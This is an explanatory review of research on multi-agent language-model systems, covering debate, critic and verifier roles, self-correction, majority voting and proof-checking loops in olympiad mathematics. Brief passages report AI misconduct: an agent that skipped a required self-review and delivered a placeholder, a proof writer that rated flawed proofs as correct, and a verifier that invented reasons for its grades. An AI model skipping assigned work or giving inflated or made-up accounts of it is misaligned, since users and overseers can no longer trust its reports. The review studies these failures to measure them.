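# Do debate, critic and verifier roles in multi-agent language-model systems work as designed?

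## What debate, critic and verifier roles are meant to do

A multi-agent language-model system calls a language model several times on one task and gives each call its own job. One call drafts a plan, another writes the answer, and a third checks it. Developers use these systems for programming, mathematics and question answering, and they usually expect the division of labour to catch mistakes that a single call would miss.

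The best-known designs date from 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model criticise its own draft and then rewrite it. Two months later, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. That summer, *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) staffed whole simulated software companies with language models.

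### How one model becomes a team

The members of such a team usually all use the same model. Each member is an agent, which is a language model with its own instructions and message history, and sometimes with tools such as a web search or a program runner. The instructions that define an agent's job are called its role prompt. ChatDev puts them in the system message, the text a model receives before any conversation. The prompt states the agent's role, the current subtask, the tools it may use and the conditions for stopping. Hong and colleagues give each role a name, a profile, a goal and constraints.

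*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) treats a role prompt as a contract that lists what the agent must do, such as break the problem into steps, and what it must not do, such as state a final answer. The prohibitions matter as much as the duties, because without them a planner can solve the whole problem and pass the solution along, leaving the labour undivided. But the contract is only text and can't force the model to comply, so the system may not run as designed.

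Agents share only the text that the surrounding software copies from one prompt into another. In Du and colleagues' debates, each agent receives the full answers of all the others. ChatDev passes on only the finished product of each phase, to keep prompts short. MetaGPT's agents post documents to a common pool, and each role receives the kinds it subscribes to. These choices limit what a role can do. For example, a reviewer that receives the code but not the user's request cannot tell whether the code does what the user asked.

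A multi-agent system also needs an order of turns and a way to decide when the work is finished. In ChatDev, an instructor and an assistant alternate, and a subtask ends after two code revisions that change nothing or after ten rounds. In the team that Yang and colleagues study, the last agent in line decides, because an answer is submitted for grading only if that agent approves it.

The decision rule that ends a debate can matter a great deal. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) changed only this rule in a three-agent debate. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, three voting rules averaged 54.8%, while rules that made the agents converge on one shared answer averaged 28.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, the convergence rules did better, at 36.0% against 31.1%. A fourth voting rule, which let agents endorse any number of answers, often produced no decision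 because they endorsed all of them. The agents ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Still, if an experiment changes the roles and the decision rule together, its results can't show which change affected the score.

### One task, three agents

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The planner, prompted to break the task down and write no code, produces a short specification: sort the list; return the middle entry if the number of entries is odd, or the average of the two middle entries if it is even; raise an error if the list is empty. The executor receives the request and the specification and writes the function, but for lists with an even number of entries, its function returns the upper of the two middle entries instead of their average.

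The verifier now has the request, the specification and the code, and must accept or reject the code. If it only reads the code, it might miss the error, because the code looks tidy and gives the right result for any list of odd length. Running the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 exposes the error, since it returns 3 instead of the 2.5 that the specification requires, and the verifier can then reject the code. The output of that run is external feedback, meaning information the model did not produce itself. The expected value of 2.5 still came from a model, though, and a wrong expected value would make the verifier reject correct code. After a rejection, the executor gets the failing case and tries again until the verifier accepts the code or the budget runs out.

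MetaGPT divides this pattern among five roles. A Product Manager writes the requirements, an Architect turns them into file lists and interfaces, a Project Manager hands out tasks, an Engineer writes the code and a QA Engineer writes tests. Hong and colleagues report that review in their first version missed errors, so they had the Engineer run unit tests and retry up to three times. That raised the solve rate by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two collections of short programming problems.

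### What each role promises

Multi-agent debate is meant to expose errors. When independent answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the agents know where to look for a mistake. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. After the first answers, each agent received the others' solutions and was asked for an updated response. In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have achieved. For debate to work, the agents must make different mistakes, and an agent with a correct answer must not drop it too easily. Du and colleagues found their agents rather agreeable, and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

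A critic, or reviewer, comments on another agent's work so that someone can repair it. Its comments are useful only if they improve the next draft. Madaan and colleagues ask for feedback that identifies a particular passage and suggests a concrete change. On a task that required rewriting texts to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with such feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

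A verifier is meant to stop bad work by deciding whether work is acceptable. It doesn't have to suggest improvements, but its verdicts must be correct. It can fail by approving broken work or by rejecting sound work, which wastes effort and may keep a good answer from being released. Which failure does more harm depends on the use. Where a panel of models votes on acceptance, the number of approvals required determines the balance between the two failures. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) offers a way to choose that number when the failures are not equally harmful. An agent's title is a poor guide to its role. For example, the "Reviewer" in the team of Yang and colleagues both comments on answers and controls their release, so it is both a critic and a verifier.

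### Why a vote is the fair comparison

A team of three agents makes at least three calls to the model. The simplest alternative is to use those calls to ask the same question three times and take the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) called this method self-consistency; it is also known as majority voting. The model generates each answer without seeing the others, and the answers differ because it samples its words with some randomness.

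The arithmetic comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. In a simple example, five independent voters choose between two possible answers, and each voter is right 70% of the time.

| Voters who are right | Probability | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | right |
| 4 | 36.0% | right |
| 3 | 30.9% | right |
| 2 or fewer | 16.3% | wrong |

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time without any discussion. With nine such voters, the majority would be right 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time.

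This calculation assumes that the voters err independently. If they do, and each is right 70% of the time, a five-to-nil verdict is right nearly 99% of the time, while a three-to-two verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. If the five voters always err on the same questions, every verdict is five to nil and is still right only 70% of the time. The votes alone don't reveal which situation holds. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one.

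Real models fall between the extremes, and in one careful measurement they fell close to the bad one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, where independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model managed 71.8%. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes,

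n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n comes to 2.18. Two thirds of the items were ones on which the human annotators showed medium or high disagreement, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall, though.

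Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because correct reasoning converges on one value while mistakes tend to scatter. Wang and colleagues took forty samples per question from PaLM-540B, a Google model, and voting raised its accuracy on the GSM8K set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can succeed even when each sample is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are diverse. Voting doesn't suit essays or long programs, because two of them almost never match and so there is no most common answer to pick.

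In a debate, the agents answer independently before they read each other's answers. If a debating team beats a single call, the whole gain may therefore come from this opening round, and later experiments suggest that the discussion itself often adds little. Measuring what the discussion adds requires comparing the team with a vote among independent answers at a matched budget, meaning that both may use the same amount of some stated resource, such as calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

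### Load-bearing and decorative roles

A role ablation removes or changes one role and holds the rest of the system fixed. Yang and colleagues call a component load-bearing if removing or altering it reproducibly lowers performance while the number of calls and the available information stay matched. It is easy to change either one by accident. Deleting a reviewer also removes its calls, which the system could have used for another attempt. Feedback often reaches an agent through the same template that holds its role, so deleting the role text can also remove the test results. A role is decorative if it appears in the design but removing it does not change the result it is meant to ensure.

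Ablations of the early role teams are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of teamwork. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from all of ChatDev's prompts, its quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, mostly because far fewer programs ran (58% instead of 88%). Some of this drop may have little to do with teamwork, because a single agent could have followed the same instructions. For example, the programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role description mentioned a preference for them, and wrote command-line programs without that line.

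The share of ChatDev programs that ran rose from 74% before code review to 81% after it and 88% after testing. The overall score barely changed during review, from 0.369 to 0.372, because the programs also became less complete. Qian and colleagues did not compare these results with another use of the same number of model calls.

Hong and colleagues tested different combinations of MetaGPT roles on two tasks. Code from the Engineer alone scored 1 out of 4 for running correctly. Adding all three managing and design roles raised the score to 4 and the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. They did not vary the QA Engineer, the role whose only job is checking.

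Even a clean gain in the final score would leave open where it came from. Imagine an executor that solves 90 tasks in 100 and a verifier that approves everything. The team scores a respectable 90%, and all ten failures go out with an approval attached. Or imagine a planner that ignores its instructions and solves the problem outright. The score may well rise, because the system now gets two attempts, but no planning took place. For any role, then, there are three things to ask:

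- Does removing the role change the outcome? A role ablation at matched budget and information can settle this.
- Does the agent do the assigned job? For a verifier the telling figure is the false-accept rate, the share of failing work that it approves.
- Does anyone act on its output? For a critic this is critique uptake: how often a correct criticism changes the next answer.

The answers can differ, as the maths results of Madaan and colleagues illustrate. The feedback loop barely raised the share of problems ChatGPT solved, from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of instances, the feedback was that everything looked good. About a quarter of the first answers were wrong, so if the 74.8% and 94% figures describe the same problems, the critic approved at least three quarters of the wrong answers. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source could flag which answers were wrong, so the rewriting step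 was not the main obstacle.

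## A model asked to check its own answer

In the simplest checking role, a single model answers a question, is prompted to look for mistakes in its answer, and then answers again. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model has only the question and its own text to work from, with no test results, search or known answer to compare with. Several groups reported large gains from self-correction in 2023. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the improvement to other causes.

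### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three prompts, which asked a model for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer in light of the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. To save money, they tested GPT-4 and two other models on a sample of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets.

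In earlier experiments, the software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that stopping rule.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
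| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Only wrong answers, identified with the answer key, went back for revision. On a multiple-choice test, that alone can produce most of the gain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two blind guesses among the four left after a wrong answer succeed half the time. Blind guessing would have lifted GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

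Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The loss in accuracy varied a lot between models. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, while GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, a difference of three questions in 200. Rewording the review prompt never produced a gain, but GPT-4-Turbo's results are better evidence of no benefit than of serious harm.

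Some of the earlier gains came from an incomplete first prompt. One task in Madaan and colleagues' *Self-Refine* asked the model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. Self-correction then raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. They also found that debate did no better than a vote over the same number of responses.

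### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to improve its answer because it missed the mistake or because it found the mistake but couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. Annotators without special expertise labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step or correctly reported no mistake in only 52.87% of cases.

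In the repair test, the software cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the step marked as the mistake, had the model rewrite that step until it changed, and let it continue from there. PaLM 2 repaired between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. It still repaired between 5% and 22% when the location was chosen at random, so part of the benefit came from trying again. But on most tasks the true location led to roughly twice as many repairs as a random one, which supports the view that finding a mistake is harder than fixing it.

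Tyen and colleagues also trained a small model to find mistakes and tested it on a kind of puzzle it had not seen in training. It did better than a prompted PaLM 2, a much larger model, on four of the five tasks, but it never located more than 38% of mistakes. In their simulations, correction fixed more answers than it spoiled on most tasks only when the mistake finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time.

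### When a second look pays

Whether revision helps depends on how often it repairs, how often it does damage, and how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. Revision fixes a share b of the wrong answers and breaks a share a of the right ones. The new accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The change is therefore b(1 − p) − ap, which is positive only when

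p < b / (a + b).

If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, the threshold is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. With equally good reviewing, a model that starts at 60% rises to 65%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. Tyen and colleagues give a similar example from their object-tracking task, in which supplying the mistake's location would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

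The requirement is stricter for strong models. At 95% accuracy, the share of errors fixed must be more than 19 times the share of right answers broken. A strong model's remaining errors are also likely to be hard for it to detect, so the share it fixes may well shrink as its accuracy rises.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that the same threshold holds for agents that exchange messages over several rounds. If a and b stay constant and add up to no more than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards b / (a + b), from above or below, so more rounds can't make up for a checker that breaks too many right answers. In the example above, a model that starts at 60% reaches 65%, then 68.75%, and never passes 80%.

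Newer experiments report how many answers changed in each direction, so the rule can be applied to them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran five models on tasks they expected to suit revision. One was SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true; these are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. The others included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The shares and thresholds below are calculated from their counts.

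| Model and task | First answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 58% | 1% | 99% | 82.9% |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 89% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 22% | 20.0% |

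On SAT, the models do seem to check their answers, since they fixed many wrong ones and almost never abandoned a right one. In the last row, DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned 63% of its right answers, but its score still rose because it had so few to lose. That gain is weak evidence that the model can recognise errors, and answering each question afresh might have helped as much. Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with a procedure of two or three calls and did not test a vote among several answers, so extra computing may explain part of the other gains too. Within BBEH, though, revision helped more on the puzzles whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65), which extra computing alone would not obviously explain.

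The pattern persists on realistic work with recent models. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests whether models make the right call at turning points in research projects. Five models could reread the project files and change their answers, with no hint about whether they had been right. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, which raised mean accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. These figures imply about 2,500 answers, of which the models fixed roughly 28% of the wrong ones and broke 31% of the right ones. At those rates, a review would lower the accuracy of a model that started above about 47%. A second review lowered the mean to 42.3%. The same rates would have raised it again, since 44.0% is below that threshold, so they must have worsened between the rounds, and the assumption that a and b stay constant doesn't hold here.

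Self-review sometimes has almost no effect. In a control experiment with four models, *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) found that self-review changed each model's score by at most five questions out of 500. An agent may also skip the review. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to reread its report and record the weakest point. Instead, it delivered a placeholder saying that the weakest point would be filled in later.

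### The same error under another label

If models are poor at criticising their own work, a separate critic could do it instead. Some evidence suggests this could help even when the critic runs on the same model. Tsui tested 14 open models and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) puts the average failure rate for this "blind spot" at 64.5% and uses the result to argue for reviewing work in a fresh session.

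Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked how much of this depends on the label alone. A chat model receives text in labelled parts, such as a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own earlier reasoning. They planted a false claim in the model's reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only tasks on which the model carried on without objecting. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the control condition, the claim appeared only in the reasoning. In the other conditions, an identical copy also appeared as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note from the system's memory. A judge model recorded whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

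Relabelling the claim raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B's correction rate rose from 0% to 86.7% when the claim was labelled as a memory. Repetition doesn't seem to explain the increase, because repeating the claim in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised its rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 when the same words were labelled as a memory.

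This is a good reason to expect a separate critic to object more readily than the model that wrote the draft, but the final answers won't necessarily improve. When Chen and colleagues checked the two large open models' final answers on maths, both models were already right in 70% to 77% of the control runs, because they had worked around the false claim without pointing it out. None of the labels changed those rates significantly.

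The experiment also did not test whether the model could find an error, because the relabelled message contained only the false claim. A real critic must find the error in a whole draft, and Tyen and colleagues' models failed at this. Each combination had only 30 tasks. Models trained to reason at length also had less to gain from relabelling. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged the claim every time, whatever the label.

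Models can also agree too easily with text from outside. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* reports results for questions that a reviewer had answered correctly alone and another model had missed. Reviewers kept 99.8% of these right answers in maths and 91% on knowledge questions after reviewing their own work, but only 65% and 44% after reviewing the other model's answer. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim presented as a memory 3.3% of the time, but adding a sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised this to 70%. A critic whose prompt describes the draft as an expert's work might be similarly easy to persuade.

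### Planted errors and natural errors

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, can recover from an error without openly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four such models. On GSM8K problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, which Phan and colleagues call hidden self-correction. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

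The models rarely recovered when the errors were their own. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of the ordinary GSM8K questions, and its final answer was right in about one ninth of those cases. The other models recovered even less often. This is probably because planted errors appear in problems that the model can usually solve, while its own errors occur mostly in problems that it can't. If so, any experiment with planted errors, including the relabelling experiment, will overstate how well a model catches its own.

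Phan and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the recoveries from ordinary runs. Artificially strengthening this pattern raised Qwen3-4B's score from 77% to nearly 90% on GSM8K problems with a planted error. On ordinary tests, the gains were usually a few percentage points or less.

### Training a model to check itself

The models in the 2023 experiments were prompted to check their work but had not been specifically trained to do it. Developers later trained models for this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe trains a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R rewards both the final outcome and the checking steps.

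In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematical proofs. When they asked their model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for grades close to the mathematicians' grades. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right low grade for an invented reason, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. After they added this model's judgment to the reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

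They then trained the proof writer to produce a proof followed by an honest assessment of it. For a correctly formatted response, the reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score).

A worthless proof earns 0 if the model rates it perfect and 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model scores highest by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

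For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the most promising, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It had no outside feedback while solving the problems, so a model can evidently check difficult reasoning effectively. But its training used human grades, and the search ran more than 4,000 checks per problem in the first round alone. The competition results do not show how much the training and the search each contributed.

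### Where the gains in olympiad mathematics come from

A newer system comes closer to separating the causes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 IMO using three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one trained on examples of proofs and critiques, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. The system used no proof checker, other tools or internet access. The official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold.

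Together the three versions wrote 384 proofs per problem. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks all 16 times. Otherwise the models used the critiques to revise the best proofs, for up to eight rounds.

Moshkov and colleagues tested parts of this design on 30 problems worth 210 points, with a jury of three models from other companies as graders:

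- The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 135 when it wrote 128 proofs per problem. Doubling the number of proofs raised this only to 139.
- Spending about the same number of tokens on 64 proofs from the other trained version raised the score to 159.
- The version trained by reinforcement learning reached 180 when it could also revise its proofs over eight rounds, and the full system reached 188.

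Independent attempts by a single model soon stopped helping much, so repeated sampling doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, and revision probably contributed a good deal. But the budgets weren't matched, since eight rounds allow up to 1,024 attempts, far more than the 256 in the sampling test. Special training helped too, but the loop also improved the general release's results. The general release had an accepted proof for 5 problems after the first round and 23 after the eighth, and ended with 162 points.

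The design also limits the damage from bad revisions. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, a new answer replaced the old one, so revising a right answer into a wrong one meant losing the right answer. Here the old proof stays in the pool with its score, and a worse version doesn't have to replace it, which keeps *a* low in the break-even rule. Keeping old proofs also lets the verifiers be extremely strict. In an audit of 300 proofs, the 16-verdict rule approved 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. A wrongly rejected proof can still be revised or chosen as the final submission, so the error mainly causes delay.

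Strictness does not help when all the judges miss the same error. In the audit, the system accepted one worthless proof that had received full marks in all 24 judgments from the three versions. In the competition, the system's own scores totalled about 32 points instead of 30 because its verifiers overrated its proofs for Problems 3 and 6.

Systems built on the same plan now do research mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, which combines a generator, a verifier and a reviser and solved six of ten unpublished research problems in the FirstProof benchmark. It also describes a similar loop that uses general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, far more than the models solved without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers several more systems,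 including OSVerify, in which one agent points out possible errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real.

### How far the 2023 conclusion still holds

Some language-model systems can now correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The mathematical systems do this by combining capable models with many attempts, strict checks and, in the best-documented cases, special training. The 2023 warning still applies to the simpler method that many products use, in which a prompt tells an ordinary model to check its answer and the new answer replaces the old one. This can help if the answer is easy to check or the model is usually wrong. If the model is usually right, the method is risky unless someone has measured how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

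External feedback still differs in kind from a model's check of its own answer, and a second agent does not automatically supply it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique from another model call is another inference from much the same record unless the critic has observed something new. Running a program provides a new observation, although a failing test may reveal a symptom without its cause. In mathematics, the equivalent is a formal proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically verifies every step of a proof written in its language. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) used one model to draft a proof and another to translate it into Lean, and relied on Lean's checker for a guarantee that neither model could give. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that two recent research systems, Danus and Ansatz, instead accept intermediate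 results based on a language model's review.

Feedback also has to be available where the system will run. If an agent sees hidden test results during evaluation but its users have no such tests, the evaluation will overstate how well the agent corrects itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against this, and it is the same mistake as using the answer key to decide when to stop.

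## Debate compared with a simple vote

Debate, unlike self-review, lets a model compare its answer with others. But a system that already has several answers could pick the most common one instead, which takes less compute.

In a 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues, a simple vote scored higher than debate when both used the same number of answers. Du and colleagues had earlier compared debate with a vote among three answers, although their debates produced more than three. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three GPT-3.5 agents on the full GSM8K test. After one round of discussion, the agents had produced six answers and scored 83.2%, while a vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%. After two rounds, they had produced nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

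The extra answers gave the vote an advantage. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used an easier test for debate, comparing it with a vote among the answers the agents gave before the discussion.

### A vote on the first answers

Choi and colleagues used five agents running on the same model. The agents first answered each question independently, and the most common answer was the result of the simple vote. In the debates, the agents then discussed the question for two, three or five rounds before a final vote. The debates used one of three layouts: every agent read all the others' answers, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent collected the answers and wrote the update.

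The seven tests each had 100 to 300 questions. They covered arithmetic, school maths (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and CommonSenseQA) and judging which of two chatbot replies people had preferred (HH-RLHF). The table gives average accuracy across all seven.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
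| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each agent reads some others, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With both models, the vote had a higher average than every debate setting, including the three-round settings left out of the table. The vote also needs fewer model calls. Five agents that answer and then discuss for two rounds make fifteen calls, and the vote uses only the first five.

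In Choi and colleagues' experiments, six of the nine debate settings with Qwen scored lower on average than a single agent, as did all three central-agent settings with Llama. These results contradict their statement that debate consistently outperformed a single agent.

Most of the vote's lead with Qwen comes from the two maths tests. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 81.4% and the vote 99.0%, but agents who all read one another's answers scored 76.0% after two rounds and 67.0% after five. On the other five tests, the two-round version of that debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, and the two were within eight questions of each other on every test. With Llama, the vote was slightly ahead on those five tests.

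Some of the earlier evidence for debate may reflect how the software extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers with Du and colleagues' method, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format and extracted it from that format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The reversal might occur because a debate gives each agent several chances to write its answer in a form the software recognises.

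Larger models did not change the results much. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and they tied on HellaSwag. The 32B results are weaker evidence than the others, because the model alone scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, well below the 7B model's 87.1%. That low score may mean that the software cut off or misread some answers. With three GPT-4 agents, a one-round debate stayed within about one percentage point of the vote on all four tests.

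Choi and colleagues also tested agents they call heterogeneous, but these were all copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different personas, such as a mathematician, a lawyer and a programmer. On GSM8K, the vote beat the best debate by 93.7% to 89.0%. On the medical questions, the best debate beat the vote by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

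Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong ones, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60. It then hears from one peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer gives the right answer, and the agent's belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 the peer gives a wrong answer, and it falls to 3/6. On average, the new belief is

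0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60.

The same thing happens with any number of peers. Let S be the agent's total count and p its belief in the right answer. If it hears from n peers with the same belief, it can expect np of them to be right, so its expected new belief is

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because the expected amount after the next bet equals what the gambler has now. The proof requires that the peers an agent hears from have, on average, the same belief as the agent. This holds when identical agents all read one another's answers, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others' answers or when the agents run on different models.

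Unlike debate, voting amplifies a small advantage for the right answer. Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, a vote among enough independent agents will almost certainly choose it. Their general guarantee applies only to large groups (more than 100 agents if there are four options and the right one leads by 20 percentage points), but voting can also make small groups much more accurate.

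A debate can do worse than a vote even if no agent becomes less accurate. If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and the discussion leaves each voter's accuracy unchanged, the majority is right only 70% of the time because their errors are no longer independent.

The theorem assumes that each peer's answer adds one to the count, however good or bad the argument behind it. This leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that good arguments should persuade more than bad ones. In the example, the expected belief would rise from 0.60 to about 0.63 if right answers came with better arguments and counted double, and fall to about 0.57 if wrong answers were more persuasive and counted double. Only experiments can show how closely real debates match the theorem's assumption.

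On formal logic, debate roughly matches the theorem's prediction that accuracy won't change on average. Choi and colleagues repeated individual debate rounds five times, and average accuracy after a round was always within about 2.5 percentage points of its level before. Their plots for the other tests also look nearly flat, but they begin after the agents have read one another's answers once. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the average agent scored 54.0% after the first exchange and about 49% in later rounds. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4% and then to about 73%. The theorem can't account for these losses. Something about reading the other answers made Qwen's agents worse at calculation.

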